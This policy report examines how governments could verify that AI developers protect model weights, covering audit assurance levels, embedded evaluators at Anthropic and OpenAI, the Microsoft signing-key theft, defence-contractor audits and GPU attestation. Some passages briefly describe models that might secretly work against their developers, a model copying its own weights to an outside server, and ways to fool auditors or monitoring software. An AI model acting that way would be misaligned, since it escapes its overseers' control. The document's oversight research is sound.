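Supporters of strict enforcement think market access is the best leverage anyone has. Huawei accepted years of scrutiny to sell in Britain, and the EU is a much larger market. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urge EU leaders to use this leverage. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

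Access that companies grant voluntarily is less dependable. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had not yet discussed access to its models, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. Such access also lets officials test only what a model can do, not how well the company guards the weights.

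Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it went far beyond the scope of the Act. Euronews (2026) reports a different complaint from critics of a Commission plan on AI and cybersecurity, who said that Brussels produces paperwork instead of solving problems. On theft, the second complaint is fair so far, because the Commission has collected answers but has not publicly tested any of them. It could change that by evaluating how one developer stores its weights.

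The worry about overreach is more serious if other governments copy the EU. If India and Brazil also demanded employee-level access with the logs switched off, a developer would have to open its systems to three foreign authorities, and each account would be another target for attackers. The American government would probably object well before then. The EU could avoid some of these problems by asking for evidence that doesn't require an account on the developer's systems, such as the findings of private auditors who already work inside the company. It would need some way to judge how good those auditors were.

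## Independent auditors inside American AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their offices. A foreign government that can't send its own inspectors might rely on these assessors instead, but it would need to know how thorough their assessments were.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits in which outsiders use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the relevant standards. The audits should cover four kinds of risk, including information security, which covers the theft of a model. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including three that OpenAI later chose, so they know the work but also stand to benefit if it grows.

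### Four levels of assurance

Like the levels in the Common Criteria, an AAL measures how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how secure the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's defences are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Who audits | Estimated cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, some internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
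| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems in more depth, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their inner workings, any process or decision, internal messages about safety and security | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
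| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, tamper-evident logs, physical sites at short notice | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments began soon after January 2026.

At AAL-1, auditors test one AI system for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code. They also review documents from the company and interview key staff about who is responsible for what. They can spot obvious mismatches between the company's policies and its paperwork, but they take most of its statements on trust, so they would not notice if staff ignored a rule. For example, a written policy could be enough to convince them that two people must approve every copy of the weights.

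AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read records of past decisions and ask staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. They also compare statistical patterns to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers get. This lets them detect negligence, cherry-picked results and basic security failures. In a sample of approval records, for example, they might notice that one administrator had approved his own requests. They would miss problems in systems outside the sample and long-running efforts to conceal something.

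At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system they choose, follow major decisions as the company makes them, and use software that alerts them to changes. The company accounts for its computing power, so a large undeclared training run would show up as missing computing hours. This helps a little with the coverage claim, because it could reveal a hidden cluster running a stolen or undeclared copy, though not a stored backup, which uses no chips. Tampered hardware could still fool the auditors, as could a company that had compromised the monitoring software or colluded with others. AAL-3 is the first level at which someone other than the audited company must pay.

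### "Treaty-grade" assurance

AAL-4 auditors assume that the company has ample resources and wants to cheat. Auditing had no established standard for this, so Brundage and colleagues borrowed from the verification of arms control agreements and called the result "treaty-grade". They think governments may eventually need audits at this level to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety and security standards, or to regulate companies at home.

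The auditors would regularly inspect buildings unannounced and interview staff at short notice. Managers who know when inspectors are coming can take an undeclared copy of the weights offline before they arrive. Even the United States and Japan don't currently allow each other this kind of access.

Several audit teams would work separately. If each team has a 30 per cent chance of missing an undeclared copy, and their chances are independent, two teams will both miss it 9 per cent of the time. But if both use the same search software and that software can't detect the copy, the second team adds almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want teams that share no dependencies. Without that independence, repeated checks can all fail in the same way, as when about 80 evaluations of Infineon's security chips missed the same flaw.

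Auditors would also check samples of the hardware for signs of tampering, destroying the samples in the process. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, a random sample of *m* chips includes at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. If one chip in 100 is altered, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip. If one in 10,000 is altered, the chance is about 3 per cent. Destructive testing would therefore probably catch a supplier that had altered a large share of the chips. It would probably miss a spy who had altered only the few machines that store the weights, unless the auditors deliberately chose those machines.

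Whistleblowers would receive rewards for reporting theft or any computing power that the company had not accounted for. They might know of a copy that network monitoring would not find, such as one on a drive in someone's safe. The reward would have to be large, because an employee who reports a leading AI company may give up a very well-paid career.

Other specialists would attack the verification tools themselves to see whether someone could falsify the logs or keep the monitors from detecting activity. Chips would also sign statements about the software they run. With these measures, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to miss only completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. They considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, so reaching it by late 2027 looks optimistic.

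Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't settle the resistance claim, because a developer that certainly meets SL3 might still be unable to stop a leading intelligence agency. Brundage and colleagues most want these auditors to catch deceptions such as hidden training runs and secret models without safeguards. Governments that cared mainly about theft would have to add checking protection against it to the auditors' task.

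### The first assessors move in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The accord is voluntary, and no American law requires such an audit.

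Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture to carry out embedded evaluation, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal is not exclusive, and in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic says it plans to add other evaluators.

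OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord. All four organisations study alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but each has a different task.

| Assessor | Developer | Task | Known terms |
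|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; access comparable to an employee's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | One run at first; a second assessment, of monitoring, still under negotiation |
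| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's agreements fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. The assessors see unreleased models, internal tests and training data, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But they look at selected models for a limited time and have little say over what else they may examine. Accenture might reach a higher level at Anthropic, though Anthropic concedes that many details of embedded evaluation are unsettled.

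### Whom the assessors may speak to

Apollo's researchers may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although they can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that colleagues routinely get around a safety rule. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

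In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been the contact for outside researchers investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

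OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but makes the more basic criticism that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher about the company's control over staff and access. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

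The critics are right that these limits would badly weaken an audit of weight security. An auditor who wants to know how two-person approval works at night should ask the administrator on that shift, but OpenAI might not put that administrator on the list. Messages between colleagues could also reveal habits that staff don't mention in interviews.

But OpenAI has a reasonable security argument for some restrictions, because every assessor with an employee's access is one more person a thief could bribe or hack. In an earlier review at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research worked under escort on devices that never left the building. An auditor can observe how a company controls its weights, and talk freely to the staff responsible, without being able to copy the files.

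### Theft of weights

The tasks announced so far do not include checking whether someone could steal the weights. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Accenture has announced similar work.

Safety assessments come closest to checking security against theft when they test monitoring. A model that worked against its developer might try to copy its own weights to an outside server, and Apollo or METR could learn whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI's priorities for outside assessors go a little further and include authorised tests of how AI agents interact with access controls and sealed test environments, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A human thief might have to get past some of the same controls, but could also bribe an administrator or walk out with a drive.

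Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. If those commitments include protecting model weights, Accenture could check this under the present arrangement. The White House pledge about "safety practices" could also cover weight security, if the companies chose to interpret it that way.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public service well while leaving the servers that store the weights comparatively exposed, so a good report on the service does not show that the whole company is secure. A foreign government should therefore treat a favourable report from Apollo or Transluce as no evidence either way about whether the weights could be stolen.

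The agreements are still a useful precedent. A developer that lets outsiders study alignment in its offices could let others examine its weight storage on similar terms. Those terms would determine how much a foreign government could conclude from the examination.

### Who chose and paid

Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justifies this by the urgency of the work and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out conditions for embedded evaluators' independence, including that they have no other significant business with AI developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run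 a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture seems not to meet that condition.

Taking no money from AI companies doesn't make an auditor fully independent of them. METR takes none, but it has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with company staff. Few people know this work well, and many of them have worked at these companies.

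The company's control over auditors' staff and access probably matters more than whether it pays them. Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. Developers can also set the timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model, but it got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

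A foreign government could take some of this into account if the auditor disclosed it. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. In an audit of weight storage, a developer's refusal to show the list of backups would be one of the most informative things in the report.

### Getting the full report across a border

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during their summer review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose what it had removed. A foreign official who read the summary couldn't know whether something important was missing.

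Transluce's terms are better on this point because it can state publicly whether redactions affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the ones a thief would most want.

Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They make no provision for sharing them with foreign governments. The European Commission could probably demand a full report under the AI Act. Most other governments would need the developer's consent, and the US government might object to sending a list of an American company's weaknesses abroad.

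The foreign government could instead send the auditor questions. It might ask whether the auditor found any copy of the weights that was missing from the developer's register, and at what assurance level. A spy would learn much less from a yes or no than from 61 pages. But the government would have to trust the auditor completely, because it couldn't examine the evidence.

### Foreign auditors and clearances

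Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 may require both auditors from several countries and security clearances. American limits on clearing foreigners would make it hard to have both. For example, a Japanese auditor might be able to inspect a private company's weight storage but not read a classified briefing about who was trying to break into it.

The current agreements involve no such clearance, as far as the companies have disclosed. But OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and could reject an expert nominated by a foreign government. AI companies also worry that embedded evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and they would presumably worry at least as much about foreign officials.

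An audit team could divide the work between its foreign members and Americans with security clearances. The foreign members could check the register of copies, test two-person approval with a harmless file and interview engineers, none of which requires classified information. The Americans could compare the defences with what intelligence agencies know about attackers. The foreign members would have first-hand evidence for the control claim, and some for the coverage claim, but would have to trust their American colleagues on the resistance claim.

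### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In their summer review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July, but they published their summary three months later, on 22 October. In the meantime OpenAI had expanded the system and, by its own account, repaired the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

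In October, a government could therefore have relied on a description of a system that no longer existed. Some delay is hard to avoid because a developer needs time to fix a weakness before outsiders read about it. But the delay makes the report much less useful to a government that only wants to know whether the weights are safe today.

Weight storage can change more slowly than models, so auditors could make each finding conditional, for example on the developer adding no new storage locations and giving nobody else permission to export the weights. If a condition failed, the finding would lapse and the auditor would tell the foreign government the same day. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining automatic checks of this kind with a new review after every major change or incident, and a slower, deeper review of how the company makes decisions.

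### An auditor appointed by both sides

Two governments could appoint an auditor together. Each would strike unacceptable firms from a common list, and both would pay into a fund that the developer doesn't control. Neither government could dismiss the auditor on its own, and both would receive the same conclusions.

This would remove the developer's influence over how the auditor is chosen and paid, and the cost is unlikely to prevent it. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, ten governments could split it for $500,000 each. By comparison, Anthropic plans to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation.

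Finding an acceptable firm would be harder. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI systems, and many specialise in how models behave rather than how companies guard their files. Each government might suspect the auditor of working for the other's intelligence service, and spies would target the auditor's files, as they would the Commission's. Allies could probably accept these risks. Rivals might prefer the AAL-4 approach, in which each side chooses its own team and the teams compare results. The developer would then have to let in people whom its government distrusts.

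Joint appointment also doesn't settle the audit's scope or the auditor's access. Even a carefully chosen auditor would learn little about theft if the contract covered only alignment, or if the developer picked the people to interview. The governments would have to agree on these terms before choosing a firm, and the developer would have to accept them. The best inducement may be to spare the developer other audits. A company facing separate demands from the EU, Japan and India might well prefer to open its storage systems to one team whose findings all three accept.

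## Thefts from certified companies: Microsoft in 2023 and US defence contractors

A favourable audit helps a foreign government only if companies that pass audits are harder to steal from. In 2023 spies read the email of senior American officials on a Microsoft service that had passed several kinds of security assessment. American defence contractors had for years vouched for their own compliance with a government list of controls, but government auditors found many gaps when they checked.

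### The stolen signing key

The fullest account of the Microsoft intrusion is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board consisted of senior officials and private security experts, and Microsoft cooperated with it.

When someone logs in to a hosted email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords.

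In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the board links to the Chinese government, began to do this with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key was for consumer accounts such as Hotmail and should not have opened any organisation's mailbox. But Microsoft had begun to list its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart, so the hackers could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

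The hackers targeted selected mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and entered those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, among others. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The Commerce Department had a cheaper licence and heard about the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. It couldn't reconstruct what the hackers had done earlier, because Microsoft had not collected that data for it.

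The State Department could detect this theft because the thieves were reading its own mail. An AI developer's customers cannot see the servers that store the model weights, so if the developer missed a theft, probably nobody else would notice it.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer to break its encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when software fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

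Storm-0558 had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence and lacked the logs to settle the question. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had taken the key. The board pointed out that a company in that position can't tell whether it has closed the route the thieves used.

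The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after this work was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The board listed several measures that would have prevented, limited or exposed the intrusion, and at least one large cloud provider already used each of them. Google, for example, keeps a record of the tokens it issues where possible, so that it can reject forged ones.

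### What the assessors were looking for

Microsoft held three common kinds of assurance for Office 365, which includes Exchange Online. It had an ISO 27001 certificate for security management and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls and, in the fuller version, on whether they worked over a period of months. It also had an authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which clears cloud services for use by American government agencies and requires an outside assessor to test controls from the NIST catalogue.

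These assessments all deal with the general areas in which Microsoft failed, but a company can pass them and still have the same weaknesses.

| Failure at Microsoft | What an assessor would normally check | How a company could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A key from 2016 still worked | Procedures for managing keys | The rules may not require regular replacement |
| Mail servers accepted a consumer key | Access controls, results of past attack tests | Nobody has discovered the flaw |
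| No logs showed how the key left | Whether the company keeps and reviews logs | The company has much discretion over what it logs and for how long |
| A compromised laptop joined the network | Rules for staff devices | A newly bought company may not yet follow them |

The board found that American government rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". An assessment can also miss important systems because the assessor examines only those that belong to the certified service. A consumer sign-in system could easily fall outside the boundary of a government email service. The verifying state would face the same difficulty with the coverage claim.

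Google, Amazon and Oracle also sell cloud services with FedRAMP authorisation, and the board found that they had protections for their identity systems that Microsoft lacked. A customer therefore couldn't have used the authorisation to tell which of the four companies was most exposed to this kind of attack.

The board wanted the government to re-examine older authorisations and let its own experts conduct special reviews of the most important services. It also recommended that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, check every year which protections the large cloud providers had and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. A verifying state could ask an AI developer equally specific questions, such as how old each key that can unlock the weights is and how long the developer keeps records of each key's use. The board suggested keeping such records for as long as a key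 is active and for at least two years afterwards.

### Contractors who assessed themselves

Defence contractors handle a lot of information that is sensitive but unclassified, such as technical drawings. Their contracts require them to protect it by meeting the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. At first, the Pentagon let them attest to their own compliance.

In 2019 the US Department of Defense's inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the department's security requirements. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how American industries enforce security rules, reports that the auditors found missing multifactor login, poor management of known vulnerabilities and inadequate protection of sensitive information. The study doesn't give the sample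 size, so we can't tell from it what share of contractors had these gaps.

It is easy to check whether staff need a second factor to log in, and RAND expects this measure even at SL1. If contractors got this wrong, their statements about harder matters, such as whether an administrator could copy files unnoticed, would deserve even less trust.

The US health department also relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce its rules on patient data. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found widespread non-compliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

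### The suspension of outside audits

The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes a security assessment a condition of winning a contract. Contractors with basic contract information must meet 15 requirements (Level 1), while those with more sensitive information must meet all 110 (Level 2). Self-assessments began in November 2025, and independent assessments were due to start for many Level 2 contractors on 10 November 2026.

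On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, now named the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC. *About CMMC*, the department's official page for the programme, says that contractors must still meet the security requirements, but that the government will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". A Level 2 contractor assesses itself every three years and affirms its compliance annually. It can get conditional status before it meets every requirement, provided it meets the rest within 180 days.

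Officials may not demand outside assessments in new contracts during the suspension, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that in September the Pentagon also ordered them to remove the requirement from existing contracts. A task force has been reviewing the programme, and by late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

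Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The US Small Business Administration estimated that a small company would spend about $593,800 on certification by an outside assessor, or about $388,600 if it could assess itself. If these figures are comparable, roughly two-thirds of the cost remains without the outside assessor. Suppliers had also complained of long waits for audits and told Reuters they were reconsidering defence work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026).

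There were also too few assessors. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) gives the official estimate of about 100 assessors for more than 120,000 small contractors. If each assessor completed one assessment a week, assessing every contractor once would take about 23 years. GAO recommended that the Pentagon identify outside factors that could significantly affect the programme and prepare for them, and the Pentagon agreed.

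Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the review by saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security". The Microsoft intrusion supports her point. But self-assessment has the same problem, and it provides weaker evidence of compliance. The main deterrent to a false statement is now the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors that deceive it. An insider can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

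Leading AI developers are few enough that a shortage like the one in CMMC could be avoided, at least if the checks concentrated on the systems that store weights. The American government also withdrew the audits quickly, which is a more worrying precedent for a verifying state. A foreign government that relied on them would have lost its evidence over a domestic argument about costs. An agreement on AI security should therefore require the host state to give notice before it suspends inspections, and let the verifying state arrange its own in the meantime.

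### Combining several kinds of check

Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. They found that rules work less well when the body in charge lacks legal power, staff or a reliable way to check compliance.

| What the rules protect | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Health records | Investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while reported incidents rose |
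| Payment card data | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates |
| Government data in the cloud (FedRAMP) | Delays led some agencies to use services without authorisation |
| Chemical plants | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade |
| The electric grid | The industry body could not compel companies to comply until Congress acted in 2005 |

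The strictest scheme the RAND researchers outline for developers of high-risk AI models combines audits and in-person inspections with penetration tests, in which government specialists try to break in. It would also require developers to report incidents and would protect whistleblowers. A company that failed could face growing fines, public disclosure or a suspension of its operations.

Microsoft's failures show why it makes sense to combine these checks. An auditor who asked for the creation date of every active signing key would have found the one from 2016. The audit would probably have missed the flaw in the mail servers, but penetration testers could have found it by signing a token with a consumer test key and trying it on a business mailbox.

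The decision to stop replacing keys left little trace, but an engineer who thought it reckless could have told a regulator in 2021, two years before the theft of email. A report of the 2021 intrusion, once Microsoft knew about it, might have led officials to ask which keys the hackers could have reached.

Enforcement matters because a company may know about a weakness and decide that fixing it can wait. Microsoft had planned to automate the replacement of its consumer keys but had not done so before the intrusion. A regulator with the power to set a deadline could have made that work more urgent. A verifying state would usually have to rely on the host state to impose such a deadline.

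The main argument for this combination is that simpler schemes have weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues could not say which set of rules gave the best protection, because they had too little public data on how often companies suffered breaches under each.

### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

One breach is not enough reason to dismiss certificates. Microsoft is an enormous target, and a company that stops nearly every attack by a state will still be in the news for the one it misses. Microsoft disclosed in early 2024 that Russian intelligence officers had also got into its corporate email and some of its source code. This second breach makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, but both breaches are evidence about a single company.

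A comparison of many organisations would be more useful. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme, make 92 per cent fewer claims on cyber insurance. This is encouraging, but the scheme is designed to stop common internet attacks, so the figure is little evidence of protection against intelligence agencies.

Such figures are hard to interpret because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose there are 100 careful companies, of which 5 per cent suffer a breach each year, and 100 careless ones, of which 15 per cent do. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get certified, 7 per cent of certified companies will suffer a breach each year, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Certification would appear to cut the risk almost in half even if it had no effect.

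Other biases work in the opposite direction. Large companies with valuable data are more likely to need certificates, and they also attract better attackers. A company with good logs will discover breaches that a careless one would miss, so it may report more breaches.

Selection is less of a problem for a government that only wants to predict which company is safer. A certificate that merely identifies careful companies is still useful, as long as careless ones don't bother to get it. But if a government requires the certificate for market access, careless companies will get it too, and it will be a weaker predictor of safety.

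Mitch and colleagues note that security frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already refer to standards such as SOC 2 and the NIST catalogue. If every leading developer has passed similar assessments, a verifying state can't use a pass to choose between them. It would learn more from the full reports, which can show where a control failed during testing, and from asking how long the developer took to fix the failure.

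## Hardware attestation of where model weights can run

Hardware attestation gives a verifying state evidence from the machines, whereas even a full audit report depends on the people who wrote it and the people who answered their questions. A chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, and someone in another country can check the signature. A developer can use this to control where its model runs by sending the weights abroad encrypted and releasing the decryption key only to machines whose statements it accepts.

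A certified storage system for weights could use hardware attestations, as could the level 4 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. A verifying state could collect these attestations every day without sending anyone abroad.

### A key built into the chip

The American company Nvidia sells many of the processors that run leading AI models. Two recent generations of these graphics processing units (GPUs), Hopper and Blackwell, support attestation.

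Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither the software nor the host server ever has access to this key. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts Nvidia can verify that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When the server starts, the GPU loads its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware then blocks changes until the next restart, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The GPU also measures the firmware and its settings by computing a hash, a fixed-length number that serves as a fingerprint and changes if even a single character of the firmware does.

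A GPU can't keep the weights secret alone, because an ordinary processor (CPU) supplies it with data. Nvidia therefore relies on Intel or AMD CPUs that can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The CPU encrypts this area's memory with keys that the operator's software never receives, and signs its own report on the software that started there. On Blackwell GPUs, the weights are protected in the CPU, in the GPU's memory and on the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Hopper GPUs leave the links between GPUs unencrypted.

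Up to eight Blackwell GPUs can share one protected environment, which is enough to run some very large models. Training spreads a model over thousands of GPUs, so a developer would have to attest every group of eight and encrypt the traffic between groups.

The protection slows a model only slightly. When Nvidia tested it on a model with 397 billion parameters, output fell by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the load. These are the vendor's own figures, but unless they are far off, a developer can't easily argue that attestation would make its service too slow.

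### One exchange with a data centre near Osaka

For example, an American company might want to run its newest model in a data centre near Osaka, under an agreement between Washington and Tokyo that only approved machines may run it. The company would ship the weights as an encrypted file. American officials would operate a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key and releases it only to approved machines.

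1. An operator in Osaka starts a server, and the software in its protected environment asks the broker for the key.
2. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. The CPU signs a similar report about the software in the protected environment.
4. The broker checks both signatures and traces the certificates back to the chipmakers. It also checks whether they have revoked any of these certificates.
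5. The broker compares the nonce with the one it sent, and the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this protected environment can open it, and sends it to Osaka. The server decrypts the weights inside the environment and starts the model.

*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on running AI models in protected environments, describes the same use of a nonce and approved values. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. A report from the previous day would therefore contain the wrong nonce, and altered firmware would produce measurements that don't match the approved values. If the operator corrected those measurements afterwards, the signature would no longer be valid.

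The officials can read the result without being chip specialists. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what its verification service returns, including the software versions and whether the measurements match the approved ones.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the exchange succeeds, the officials know that genuine chips responded after the broker sent its nonce and that those chips had started with approved software. This is good evidence for the control claim, and the officials get it at every start instead of once a year. Thiergart and colleagues require machines that use the weights to run only authorised software, which the measurements check directly.

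The report provides no evidence about other copies of the weights. The company had the weights in unencrypted form before it prepared the file for Osaka, and an employee could have copied them then. The broker's log would help with the coverage claim because it lists every machine that has received the key, but it would not reveal the use of an unencrypted copy, which can run without the key.

An attacker may also be able to read the weights through a bug in an approved program. Exploiting the bug doesn't change the program's hash, so the attestation report still looks valid. The chips can have flaws too. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found one in AMD's processors that let a malicious host forge attestation reports.

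It can be unclear what an approved value covers. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user who had worked out the steps of the procedure still had to ask what the measurements covered. A match with Nvidia's published value shows that a server loaded Nvidia's software. Learning what that software does would require reviewing its source code, as British engineers did with Huawei's.

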